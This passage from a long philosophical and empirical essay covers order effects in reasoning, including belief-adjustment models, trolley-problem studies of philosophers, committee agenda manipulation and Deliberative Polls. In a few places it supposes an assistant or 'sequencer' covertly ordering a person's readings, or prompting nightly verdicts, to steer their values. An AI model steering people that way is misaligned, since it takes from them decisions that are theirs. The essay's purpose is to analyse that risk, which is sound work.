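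Path dependence can also be part of a procedure's design. *Public-reason* theories of justice try to justify principles by showing that people with different values could all accept them. In John Rawls's version, people first choose principles without knowing their place in society or their idea of a good life, then consider whether the principles would remain stable among people who do know these things. John Thrasher argued in 2019 that two-stage procedures like this one, which give people different information at each stage, are path-dependent. This casts doubt on whether the result represents the reasons of the actual people it is supposed to apply to. Anyone can examine Rawls's arguments for his order of stages, whereas the person in the simulated year may never learn why one reading came before another.

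### Corrupting an answer or choosing one

Whether it is wrong to steer someone's deliberation through the order of information depends partly on what would make their verdict correct. Moral realists think moral truths don't depend on what anyone would conclude, and many expect good reasoning to converge on those truths. If they are right, someone who arranges information in an order that leads a person to the wrong verdict has caused an error. Experiments have found that order influences even professional philosophers' judgments, but a realist can reply that those philosophers had not reflected long enough or under good enough conditions.

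Subjectivists can also hope for convergence, which Carlsmith says would be convenient. If every careful path led to the same values, someone controlling the order of information could mislead a person only by cutting the process short or exploiting a flaw in it, and that would be an error on their view too. But convergence would not reassure everyone. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, yet is in some sense wrong. He doubts that idealizing subjectivism can explain why.

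People who don't expect full convergence might accept only conclusions that hold under every order. In the notation used earlier, φ has authority only if φ ∈ V(π) for every permissible order π. Carlsmith thinks at least some conclusions would pass such a test, or come close. Few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. If the test is right, a sequencer can't give a verdict authority by choosing the order, and presenting an order-dependent verdict as what the person really values would be an error. But very few conclusions may pass. In the national service example, the person rejects each of the five propositions in at least one order, so none of them passes. While a machine waits for a verdict that passes, it will follow some default, and whoever chooses that default may have more influence than the sequencer.

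A different reply lets the actual person choose. The *Synthese* paper proposes that Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose if she knew about all of them. It compares this self to a trustee, who has authority because she appointed it and uses its own judgment about what is good for her. The paper also considers a vote among her ideal selves but argues for trusteeship instead, partly because Greenie could never work out the result of the vote and might not care about it if she did. Carlsmith likewise thinks that people have to create their values by making choices, and that a hypothetical self has only as much authority as the person gives it.

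If the choice belongs to the person, steering can be legitimate. Greenie might ask a teacher to plan a year of reading, knowing roughly how it would change her, much as people choose a religious order or a medical school. The teacher would then have her permission to influence her, but secretly arranging the readings to turn her into a banker would take away a decision that was hers. The proposal is itself vulnerable to order effects, because Greenie can't consider all her ideal selves at once, and meeting the terrorist first might change how she sees the conservationist. The paper acknowledges that trusteeship solves the problem only if she would respond to the choice in a determinate way. If her response depended on the order of the introductions, whoever arranged them could choose her trustee.

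Some philosophers would accept that there is no single answer. The word "bald" is useful even though it has no exact boundary. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. In that case, a sequencer who leads the person to one of them has settled an open question rather than caused a mistake about what is good for them.

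C is the set of verdicts with full authority for a person on some question. If V(π) is outside C, the sequencer who chose π has corrupted the answer. If V(π) and V(π′) are different and both belong to C, a sequencer who prefers π to π′ has chosen between equally authoritative answers. C normally has one member for a realist, but it may have many for someone who accepts indeterminacy, and the order of the readings could then determine which becomes the person's verdict.

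Choosing between authoritative answers can still wrong someone. Suppose a will instructs an executor to give a house to any one of three nieces. Any niece is a permissible choice, but the executor abuses his position if he chooses the one who pays him. Similarly, people could object to a sequencer who ordered 365 readings to obtain a ban, even if they might have reached that verdict without interference.

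More reflection, or a comparison of several orders, might expose a corrupted answer. When several answers have equal authority, more reflection can't show which one to choose, so the dispute is about who was entitled to choose and whether they did so openly. It will often be unclear which case applies, because nobody has a list of the members of C, and a sequencer who had corrupted an answer would have an incentive to claim that several answers had equal authority.

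## Experiments on order effects in individual judgment

Someone who controls the order of information can corrupt an answer, or choose between equally good ones, only if order changes people's judgments. For about a century, psychologists have tested this, usually by giving two groups the same material in opposite orders. An *order effect* is a difference in judgment that only the order can explain. It is called a *primacy effect* if the earlier material has more influence and a *recency effect* if the later material does.

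### Two messages and the time between them

In 1925, Frederick Lund gave college students a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, then one supporting the other side. The document they read first influenced them more, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". In 1946, Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of someone when a list of the person's traits began with the flattering ones than when the same list was reversed.

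Later experiments did not consistently support Lund's law. Another experimenter reported a recency effect in 1950, and Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined the question in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies from this period found primacy, others recency, and some neither.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing explains part of this disagreement. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript of a trial about a defective vaporizer so that all the material supporting the plaintiff appeared together. Participants received one side's case, then the other's either immediately or a week later. They gave their opinions either immediately after the second case or a week after it.

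| | Opinion given at once | Opinion given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Second case follows immediately | Little effect of order | Primacy |
| Second case follows after a week | Recency | Little effect of order |

Miller and Campbell also measured what people remembered, and this did not account for the changes in their opinions. Forgetting may therefore not explain the recency effect, even though the second case was fresh when people gave their opinions and the first was a week old. If so, giving an idealized deliberator a perfect memory might not remove the effect.

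The person with 365 readings most resembles the group that showed a recency effect. They give their verdict almost a year after the first reading and a day after the last. If the sequencer could also delay the verdict, the later readings might lose some of their advantage.

The effect of order also depends on how carefully people think. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) ran two experiments that varied the order of two opposing messages and the topic's personal relevance to participants. People tend to think harder about topics that affect them. They found that the first message had more influence in situations that encouraged a lot of thought, and the second had more influence in situations that encouraged little. One explanation is that people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion that the second is less likely to change.

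*Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* describes a similar reversal in three experiments on consumers. Some participants saw a strong sign of a product's quality followed by a weak one, and others saw the same signs in the opposite order. Participants who could concentrate rated the product more highly when the strong sign came first, but distracted participants rated it more highly when the strong sign came last.

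These experiments suggest that careful thought can change whether the earliest or latest information matters most. This undermines a simple defence of idealized deliberation, that careful thought makes order irrelevant. Someone who controlled the order and expected the person to concentrate would put the most useful readings first.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring the conflicting findings together in a 1992 model. In their account, a person starts from their current level of confidence, called the *anchor*, and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. Let S be the person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and let x be the strength of the next item, from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly for it). For tasks in which each item counts for or against a claim, the new confidence is

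S + β(1 − S)x if x is positive

S + αSx if x is negative

where α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence.

Positive evidence has more effect on someone who doubts the claim, because their belief has further to rise, and negative evidence has more effect on someone who believes it. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write that the same piece of disconfirming evidence has more impact when the anchor, meaning the person's current degree of belief, is larger.

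Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and has full sensitivity, so α and β are both 1. They will see one item of strength +0.6 and one of strength −0.6.

- **Positive item first:** confidence rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- **Negative item first:** confidence falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The later item has more influence in both orders, whereas a Bayesian would reach the same final belief either way. With full sensitivity, the gap between the two final beliefs in this model equals the product of the two items' strengths (ignoring the minus sign), whatever the person's starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04, so order matters much more when the evidence on both sides is strong.

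The model predicts that order makes no difference if all the evidence points the same way, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) note in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. This follows from the formula, in which a positive item of strength 0.6 always removes 60 per cent of the person's remaining doubt and one of strength 0.2 always removes 20 per cent. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the original doubt, whichever comes first.

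The effect can become very large over several items. With three items of +0.6 and three of −0.6, the person ends at 0.94 if the positive items come last and at 0.06 if they come first. Other models of biased updating give much smaller effects. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) models someone who partly averages their own opinion with another person's, but resists opinions far from their own. If this person starts at 50 per cent and weights both opinions equally in the average, they end at about 48 per cent after hearing from an adviser at 80 per cent and then one at 20 per cent, and at about 52 per cent in the reverse order.

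### When the model predicts primacy

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency when people update after each item. They predicted primacy when people make a single judgment after seeing all of a short, simple set of evidence. In that case, the first item sets the anchor, and people adjust it too little for the later items.

They also expected long sequences to push people towards primacy, because people become less sensitive to new evidence as it accumulates. The example with two items shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose the person is fully sensitive to the first item, but their sensitivity to the second varies:

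| Sensitivity to the second item | Positive first | Negative first | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Recency |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Primacy |

This makes it hard to know what the model implies for 365 readings. The last readings should matter most if the person updates every day and stays fully alert, but the early ones should matter most if the person is hardly listening by the autumn.

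Many tests of the model come from accounting research, which *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews. Auditors are useful participants because they collect evidence one piece at a time in their work. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors and, as its title indicates, found that later evidence weighed more. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found this recency effect when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items differed more in strength, as the formula implies, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

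Professional experience does not reliably prevent order effects either. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, gave tax professionals information about ambiguous tax questions. The order of the information affected only the experienced professionals, while the client's preferred answer affected only the inexperienced ones. The experienced group had apparently learned to resist pressure from clients but not the influence of order.

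These studies support the prediction of recency when people judge mixed evidence step by step. They provide less evidence about long sequences, where the model allows the order effect to change direction.

### Asking for a verdict along the way

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) shows that a question asked between two readings can create an order effect. It reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Most of them read, in one order or the other, a text about individual studies that seemed to support homeopathy and a text about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they rated after each text how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy.

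In the first experiment, people who read the favourable studies first were 16 percentage points more likely to abandon their belief and end up saying that homeopathy was ineffective than people who read the consensus first. The difference was 15 points in the second experiment. In the third, it was 18 points among people who gave the rating in between. Among people who didn't, those who read the favourable studies first were 3 points less likely to say that homeopathy was ineffective, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

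The paper attributes the effect to people's desire to be consistent. After reading favourable studies, participants in the first experiment rated the research at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.8 among those who had just read the consensus. On this account, having said that they trusted the research, they found it harder to dismiss when it contradicted their views. The paper also considers an explanation based on Hogarth and Einhorn's model, in which giving a rating encouraged people to update step by step and so to give the second text more weight. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

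Under either explanation, a sequencer has another way to influence the verdict. If an assistant asks the person in the simulated year what they think every evening, the answers could affect how the person reads the next day's text, even if the assistant seems only to be keeping a record. The person could reduce the risk by deciding in advance when to state an opinion.

The direction of the effect may also depend on what researchers measure. Mengran Xu and Richard Petty found in 2024 that people said they were more open to the other side when a message opposing their view acknowledged that view at the end. The homeopathy experiments instead measured whether people reported a change of belief.

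### Early leaders and mock trials

People can also give too much weight to early evidence because it affects how they interpret what comes later. Kurt Carlson, Margaret Meloy and Edward Russo studied this in consumer choice in 2006 and called it *leader-driven primacy*. If the first thing a shopper learns favours one of two products, that product becomes the leader, and the shopper tends to interpret later information as more favourable to it than they otherwise would. A seller can therefore help a product by choosing which of its attributes to present first.

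Discounting evidence against one's current leaning could make the order of information matter a great deal. In the earlier example of six readings, three favoured a claim 3 to 1 and three opposed it 3 to 1. Suppose a person starts at 50 per cent and counts each reading correctly, except that they count any reading against their current leaning as only 2 to 1. If the favourable readings come first, the person's odds on the claim rise to 27 to 1 and then fall to 27 to 8, which is 77 per cent. If the opposing readings come first, the person ends at 23 per cent.

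Even when the two sides alternate, the person still ends at 77 per cent if the favourable reading comes first in each pair, because they always lean towards the claim when an opposing reading arrives. A sequencer required to alternate strictly could therefore choose the verdict just by deciding which side goes first.

Trials are a practical setting for studying order effects, since one side has to speak first. Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein found a recency effect among mock jurors in their 2005 paper *Finishing Strong*. Other experiments have found that a weak argument can make jurors less likely to believe the side that offers it. A prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence may make the defendant seem more likely to be innocent.

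*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested why the effect happens with a game based on a courtroom. Two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One wanted the judge to think the sticks' average length was more than five inches, and the other wanted the judge to think it was less. Each could reveal one stick. The 723 participants played the judge and, in a separate part of the experiment, said which stick they expected a contestant to show first.

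If the contestant arguing for "longer" revealed a six-inch stick, the stick was, at face value, weak evidence for their side. But a judge could also infer that the contestant had nothing better to show. The 485 participants who expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence apparently reasoned this way. After seeing a weak item, they rated the contestant's claim 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 participants rated it 50.1 on average.

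About two-thirds of the participants therefore expected a partisan to open with the best evidence and drew conclusions when that didn't happen, which is a simple way of treating the order as evidence. But everyone in the game knew what each contestant wanted. Someone whose assistant claims to be neutral would have no reason to be suspicious of a weak first reading.

### Moral judgments by philosophers

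Moral judgments resemble the verdicts of idealized deliberation more than judgments about sticks or tax do. Philosophers who specialize in ethics seem well placed to resist order effects, because they have spent years reflecting on difficult cases.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some questions used versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In *Push*, someone can save the five only by pushing a person in front of the boxcar. Most people think pushing is worse.

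People who considered Push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike, because they tended to condemn both. People who considered Switch first often approved of the switch and then condemned the push. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for the other groups. The experiment also used cases about moral luck, such as drunk driving that either kills somebody or does no harm, and cases comparing harmful acts with failures to help.

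In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the trolley part of the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They added a case called *Drop*, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two cases, and rated the actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

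| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The middle of the scale, 4, meant neither good nor bad, so participants on average rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good if they saw that case first, and as slightly bad if they had just considered killing someone more directly. The effect was moderate for Switch (0.62 standard deviations) and smaller for Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18).

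The order also affected how people compared the two actions. When Switch came first, 24 per cent rated it the same as Push, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. The corresponding figures for Switch and Drop were 46 and 70 per cent.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only judgments about normally acceptable actions, and only when an unacceptable action comes immediately before them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results fit the general pattern, although judgments about Push and Drop also shifted a little. If the pattern holds more widely, a sequencer would find it easier to turn people against something they accept than to win their approval for something they condemn. In the simulated year, for example, an essay about cruelty to dogs just before one about pig farming might change judgments more than the same essays in reverse order.

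A change like this isn't necessarily a mistake. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog that seeing Switch first draws attention to how the agent only diverts an existing threat, while seeing Push first draws attention to the agent's acting at all. Both are real features of the case. This explains why each order might seem reasonable to the person who followed it, but we still don't know how much weight either feature deserves.

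### Whether expertise or reflection helped

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a group of philosophers less affected by order and couldn't find one. The effects were no smaller among those who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two actions alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The larger gap among ethicists could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialists are less affected by order.

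They also asked half the participants to reflect. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the instructions told them to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of the case. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection affected their judgments, since 39 per cent rated the two actions alike, compared with 54 per cent in the other group. But it didn't reduce the effect of order, even though the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small reduction.

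The participants also answered questions based on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The wording strongly affected philosophers' answers. On the first such question, 79 per cent of them chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32 per cent when the options described lives saved. Each participant then saw a similar problem with the other wording, and their answers to it were closer to what people usually chose under the first wording. Many participants seem to have carried part of their first answer over to the second problem.

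This result counts against one argument that the original effect was rational. David Mandel has suggested that people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. But as Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out, the wording means the same thing whether it comes first or second, so this reading doesn't explain why the effect shrinks on the second problem.

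A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog asked what would happen if philosophers learned about order effects and then reconsidered their answers. Schwitzgebel thought learning about them might reduce the effects, but could also increase them by making people more anxious to be consistent.

### Whether order changed moral principles

People in these experiments judge the first case before they see the second, so a difference in that judgment might disappear once they have seen all the cases. Their views on general principles are a better test of path dependence because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about them at the end, when everyone had considered the same cases.

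One question in 2012 was about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. Many philosophers use it to explain why pushing is worse than diverting the boxcar. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first.

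The difference was larger when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. Among philosophers, 70 per cent accepted the doctrine when both pairs were ordered to make people distinguish between the cases, and 28 per cent did when both were ordered to make people treat the cases alike. Among people with doctorates in philosophy who specialized in ethics or were competent to teach it, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. If these results are right, rearranging a few short cases could change which side most specialists take in a famous philosophical dispute.

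But the effect on principles did not appear in the 2015 study. 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the earlier effect. Unlike the earlier study, this one left out the moral luck cases and included the disease problems, and half its participants were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the original, which is too few to tell whether the earlier effect had disappeared.

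In the 2012 results, order affected philosophers' views on double effect and moral luck but not on the difference between acts and omissions, and the pattern was reversed for other academics. The effect on judgments about particular cases, however, appeared in both studies, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later research has confirmed it. There is good evidence that order affects how philosophers judge individual cases, but how often it changes the principles they end up with is uncertain.

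Schwitzgebel interprets the 2012 results as evidence that philosophers often choose principles afterwards to justify judgments that order has already influenced. One commenter replied that basing principles on judgments about cases is a legitimate method in ethics. Schwitzgebel answered that this method might even lead to the truth, but if people's principles change with influences they would reject, then stable principles aren't guiding their judgments. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of moral philosophy against this kind of criticism, partly by appealing to what expertise with thought experiments requires.

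### From a short session to a lifetime of study

Participants in these studies worked for minutes, not days, and usually read only a few short texts. Even those whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect typically spent less than two minutes on a case. None of these experiments gave people several days to reread the material, discuss it with others and revise their answers. The copies Carlsmith imagines, who think for a thousand years, would have far more opportunity to notice that they had treated similar cases differently.

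There is a little evidence about longer periods of reflection. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that the order in which philosophers invented trolley cases may have influenced the whole debate. Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley even when the side track loops back towards the five, so that the one person's body stops the trolley. They first met this case alongside the ordinary version of Switch. Otsuka gave his students a case like Push and then a new version of the looping case, and most of those who gave an opinion thought it was wrong to kill the one person in either.

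If Otsuka is right, decades of expert discussion had not removed the effect of order. But in a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presented the cases and the view the author reached, though an author may have encountered the cases in a different order.

The average effects are also hard to apply to a single deliberator. The share of people who rated Push and Switch alike was 21 percentage points higher when Push came first than when Switch did. At least 21 people in 100 would therefore have compared the cases differently in the other order, but many of the rest might not have changed their minds. A sequencer who knew only this average could shift a large survey's result but would often fail to steer a particular person.

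But averages can also hide order effects. If 30 people in 100 always side with whatever they read first and another 30 with whatever they read last, an experiment that compares average judgments under the two orders will show no difference. A sequencer who could tell the two groups apart could steer all 60 people.

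## Experiments and field studies of order in group decisions

A group might be harder to steer than someone reading alone, because one member may notice what another has missed, or ask why the group is taking things in a particular order. Researchers have tested the order of votes in committees since the 1970s, but they have rarely varied the order in which a group hears information.

### An agenda for a flying club

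In the 1970s, a large flying club had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. Two members, Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine, had their own views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

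With 300 possible fleets, even a knockout would take 299 votes. An agenda can save time by breaking the choice into questions that each rule out many fleets at once, but writing those questions gives a person extra power over the result. A smaller club might have nine members and three options: all small planes, a mixed fleet, or all large planes.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
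|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small | Mixed | Large |
| 3 | Large | Mixed | Small |
| 2 | Mixed | Large | Small |

The mixed fleet would beat the small planes by five votes to four and the large planes by six to three, so it wins in any order if the club compares two fleets at a time. But the first vote could instead be on whether all the planes should be the same size. If members vote for whichever answer keeps their favourite fleet available, seven vote yes, which rules out the mixed fleet. The large planes then beat the small ones by five to four. If the first vote had been on whether to buy any large planes, the mixed fleet would have won.

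Whoever writes the questions has to know how members choose between bundles of options. Everyone in this club ranks either an all-small or an all-large fleet last. If members cared most about avoiding their worst outcome, they would all reject a fleet of one size, and the mixed fleet would win at once.

In 1977, Levine and Plott reported that they had written an agenda for a real club, intending it to produce the fleet they wanted, and that the club chose that fleet. The case showed that someone could use an agenda this way in a real decision with money at stake, but the club voted only once and might have chosen the same fleet under a different agenda.

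They then ran committees in a laboratory, paying each participant an amount that depended on the group's choice. The experimenters therefore knew what each participant wanted and could give different agendas to groups with the same preferences. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not claim to know how wide that range was or exactly which principles explained the influence.

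A designer can also steer a group's decision in less obvious ways than by ordering the votes. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob report experiments in which a designer steered groups by choosing subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The groups' choices were close to what the theory predicted, and participants thought the process was fair. Someone in a simulated year might likewise feel fairly treated by an assistant that was steering them, so asking them afterwards whether they were treated fairly would be a poor safeguard.

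### Whether looking ahead protects a group

The nine members could protect themselves by thinking about the second vote during the first. They would see that choosing planes of one size leads to large planes. Six of them prefer a mixed fleet to that, so those six would vote no and the agenda would fail.

Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that members of laboratory committees rarely voted strategically at first, but did so more often after repeating the same decision with the same agenda. The flying club met only once, so its members had no such practice. A person would normally go through an idealized deliberation only once too, while a sequencer able to run simulations could practise any number of times.

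Foresight also protects voters less than theorems about pairwise voting suggest. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* notes that earlier work on strategic voters covered only *amendment agendas*, in which two options compete and the winner faces the next. Real legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other types. When an agenda setter can choose any type that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda influences the outcome more, even if everyone votes strategically.

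The four policies that Ali and colleagues use in their example show how large the difference can be. All three voters prefer z to w, and an agenda setter who must announce an amendment agenda in advance, with z as the current policy, can't get w if they look ahead. But suppose she announces a different kind of agenda, in which the group votes on one policy at a time and stops as soon as it accepts one:

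1. Accept w, or continue?
2. Accept x, or continue?
3. Choose between y and z.

The voters look ahead and see that y would beat z in the last vote. A majority prefers x to y, so the group would accept x in the second vote. The first vote is therefore in effect between w and x, and w wins by two to one. Voters who only tried to keep their favourite available would have rejected w unanimously, then rejected x, and ended up with y. In this case the voters' foresight helps the agenda setter, who wanted w, and leaves all three voters with a policy they like less than z.

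Reasoning carefully about where each step leads doesn't always protect a deliberator from being steered. Whether it does depends on the form of the agenda and on whether the deliberator can refuse to follow it.

### Which topic to discuss first

The members of all these committees already knew what they wanted, and only the order of voting changed. To find out whether order changes what a group wants, researchers have to vary the order in which its members hear or discuss things. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a study that did this with citizens in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002.

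The New Haven study was part of a *Deliberative Poll*, which is meant to show what the public would think if people knew more and thought harder about an issue. The organizers send a random sample of people balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts who disagree, and answer the same survey before and after. Of 1,032 people interviewed in New Haven, 133 came. They were somewhat better educated than those who stayed away, but had similar incomes.

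The participants considered whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the local airport, and whether towns should share the property taxes they collected from new businesses. A town could keep all the money, seek a voluntary agreement with its neighbours, share in return for state incentives, or share because the state required it. The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and another eight to do the reverse. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday.

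Opinions on taxes changed the most. The researchers scored how much people preferred the two non-compulsory ways of sharing to local control, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Before the weekend | After Saturday morning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Taxes first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

After the first session, the two groups were on opposite sides of the question, and a majority vote in each would have favoured different policies. A voluntary agreement could now beat every other option among those who had discussed taxes, while state incentives could still do so among those who had discussed the airport. By Sunday, a voluntary agreement could beat every other option in both groups. Someone who chose the first topic could therefore have decided the policy by ending the weekend at Saturday lunchtime, but not if they had to let the participants finish.

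The final agreement is encouraging, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. Over the whole weekend, those who discussed taxes first changed their score by about 0.10 more than the others, with a margin of error that means the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.27. The average change among all participants was only 0.36. The range is probably too narrow, because people in the same small group influence one another and so provide less information than separate individuals would.

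The airport results are similarly uncertain. Support for expansion fell by 0.16 among those who discussed the airport first and by 0.05 among the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Order may have affected what people learned. Those who discussed taxes first went from answering 24 per cent of the factual questions about tax sharing correctly to 67 per cent, while those who discussed the airport first went from 27 to 52 per cent. Perhaps people were more tired in the afternoon. The evidence that order mattered is weak, though, because there were only two questions about tax sharing.

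The experiment is also a weak test of what a sequencer could do, because it changed the order of two largely unrelated topics. Few people's views about flights would commit them to a view about business taxes, so List's model gives little reason to expect the order to matter here. Farrar and colleagues did not vary the order of information within a topic, where a sequencer would have more opportunity to influence views, for example by deciding whether participants heard first about a poor town's schools or about a neighbouring town's right to its own revenue.

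### Discussion and cyclical majorities

Deliberation may still protect a group from an agenda setter by changing how its members' preferences fit together. Majorities can't form a cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Hardly any large group meets this condition perfectly, so researchers measure how close it comes. If m is the largest number of people whose preferences fit a single line, out of n people altogether, the score is

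S = m/n

For Priya, Quinn and Rosa, whose preferences form a cycle, S is 2/3. If we put A in the middle of the line, Priya's and Rosa's preferences fit, but Quinn's don't, because Quinn ranks A last. If we put B or C in the middle, one person's preferences still don't fit.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean examined data from several Deliberative Polls in a paper published in 2013. Farrar and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, cite an earlier version of it for three findings. Deliberation generally brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. Participants who know the most at the end account for most of this change, and it is smaller on issues that have already received a lot of public attention. Deliberation seems, if anything, to reduce agreement on any particular ranking of the options, even as people come to see them as lying along the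 same line.

This is the best evidence that good deliberation reduces an agenda setter's power. Even William Riker, who thought voting cycles made the idea of a popular will meaningless, accepted that discussion could prevent cycles by giving voters a shared view of what was at issue.

In New Haven, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 for taxes but only from 0.77 to 0.81 for the airport. Discussion at the event seems to have caused much of the rise for taxes. After the first session, S for taxes had risen from 0.47 to 0.78 in the group that had discussed taxes, and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the other group. The second group finished at 0.84 after its own discussion of taxes, while the first finished at 0.76.

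Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two issues to people's familiarity with them. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had printed 74 articles on airport expansion and had mentioned tax sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start. On this account, people had already done much of their thinking about the airport before they were invited to the Deliberative Poll.

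The starting scores support this explanation less than they seem to. The airport question had three options, so S couldn't fall below 0.67, because at least one option must be the last choice of no more than a third of the people. With four options, as in the tax question, the minimum is 0.33 or a little higher. Measured from these minimums, preferences on both issues began a bit less than a third of the way to perfect single-peakedness. By the end, they were about 40 per cent of the way there on the airport and 70 per cent on taxes. Farrar and colleagues mention that S tends to be lower when there are more options, but they still cite the starting scores in support of their explanation.

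An agenda setter can also keep her power when the score is high. Suppose 35 people in 100 rank A > B > C, 45 rank B > C > A, and 20 rank C > A > B. Only 20 people rank B last, so S is 0.80, the same as for taxes at the end of the weekend. But A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 65 to 35, so an agenda setter who chooses the order of votes can produce any result. This requires an unlucky combination of preferences, and cycles become less likely as S rises.

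New Haven had no cycle to begin with. Expanding the airport could beat both alternatives throughout, and state incentives could beat the other three tax policies even before the weekend, when S was only 0.52. The rise in S may have made the result more robust to small changes in opinion, but it didn't remove any opportunity for an agenda setter.

Even a score of 1 protects a group only against certain agendas. The nine members choosing planes had perfectly single-peaked preferences, with the mixed fleet in the middle. They could still end up with the large planes, because the first question on the agenda grouped the two ends of the line together and the members didn't look ahead.

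Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants might work out the common line independently, influence one another, or adopt an ordering they recognize as conventional among political elites. If people take the line from their briefing materials, whoever writes the materials can influence which option looks moderate. As the tax preferences in New Haven became more single-peaked, the policy that could beat all the others changed from state incentives to a voluntary agreement. Single-peaked preferences make a group harder to steer through the order of votes, but not through what its members learn.

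### Learning before discussing

If most people change their minds while learning about an issue, a sequencer who controls only the readings may have more influence than one who controls the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, examined this in a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question and make recommendations. This jury considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the far north of Queensland, Australia. It had twelve jurors and lasted four days, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies of public participation. The jurors visited the road and questioned witnesses before writing their report.

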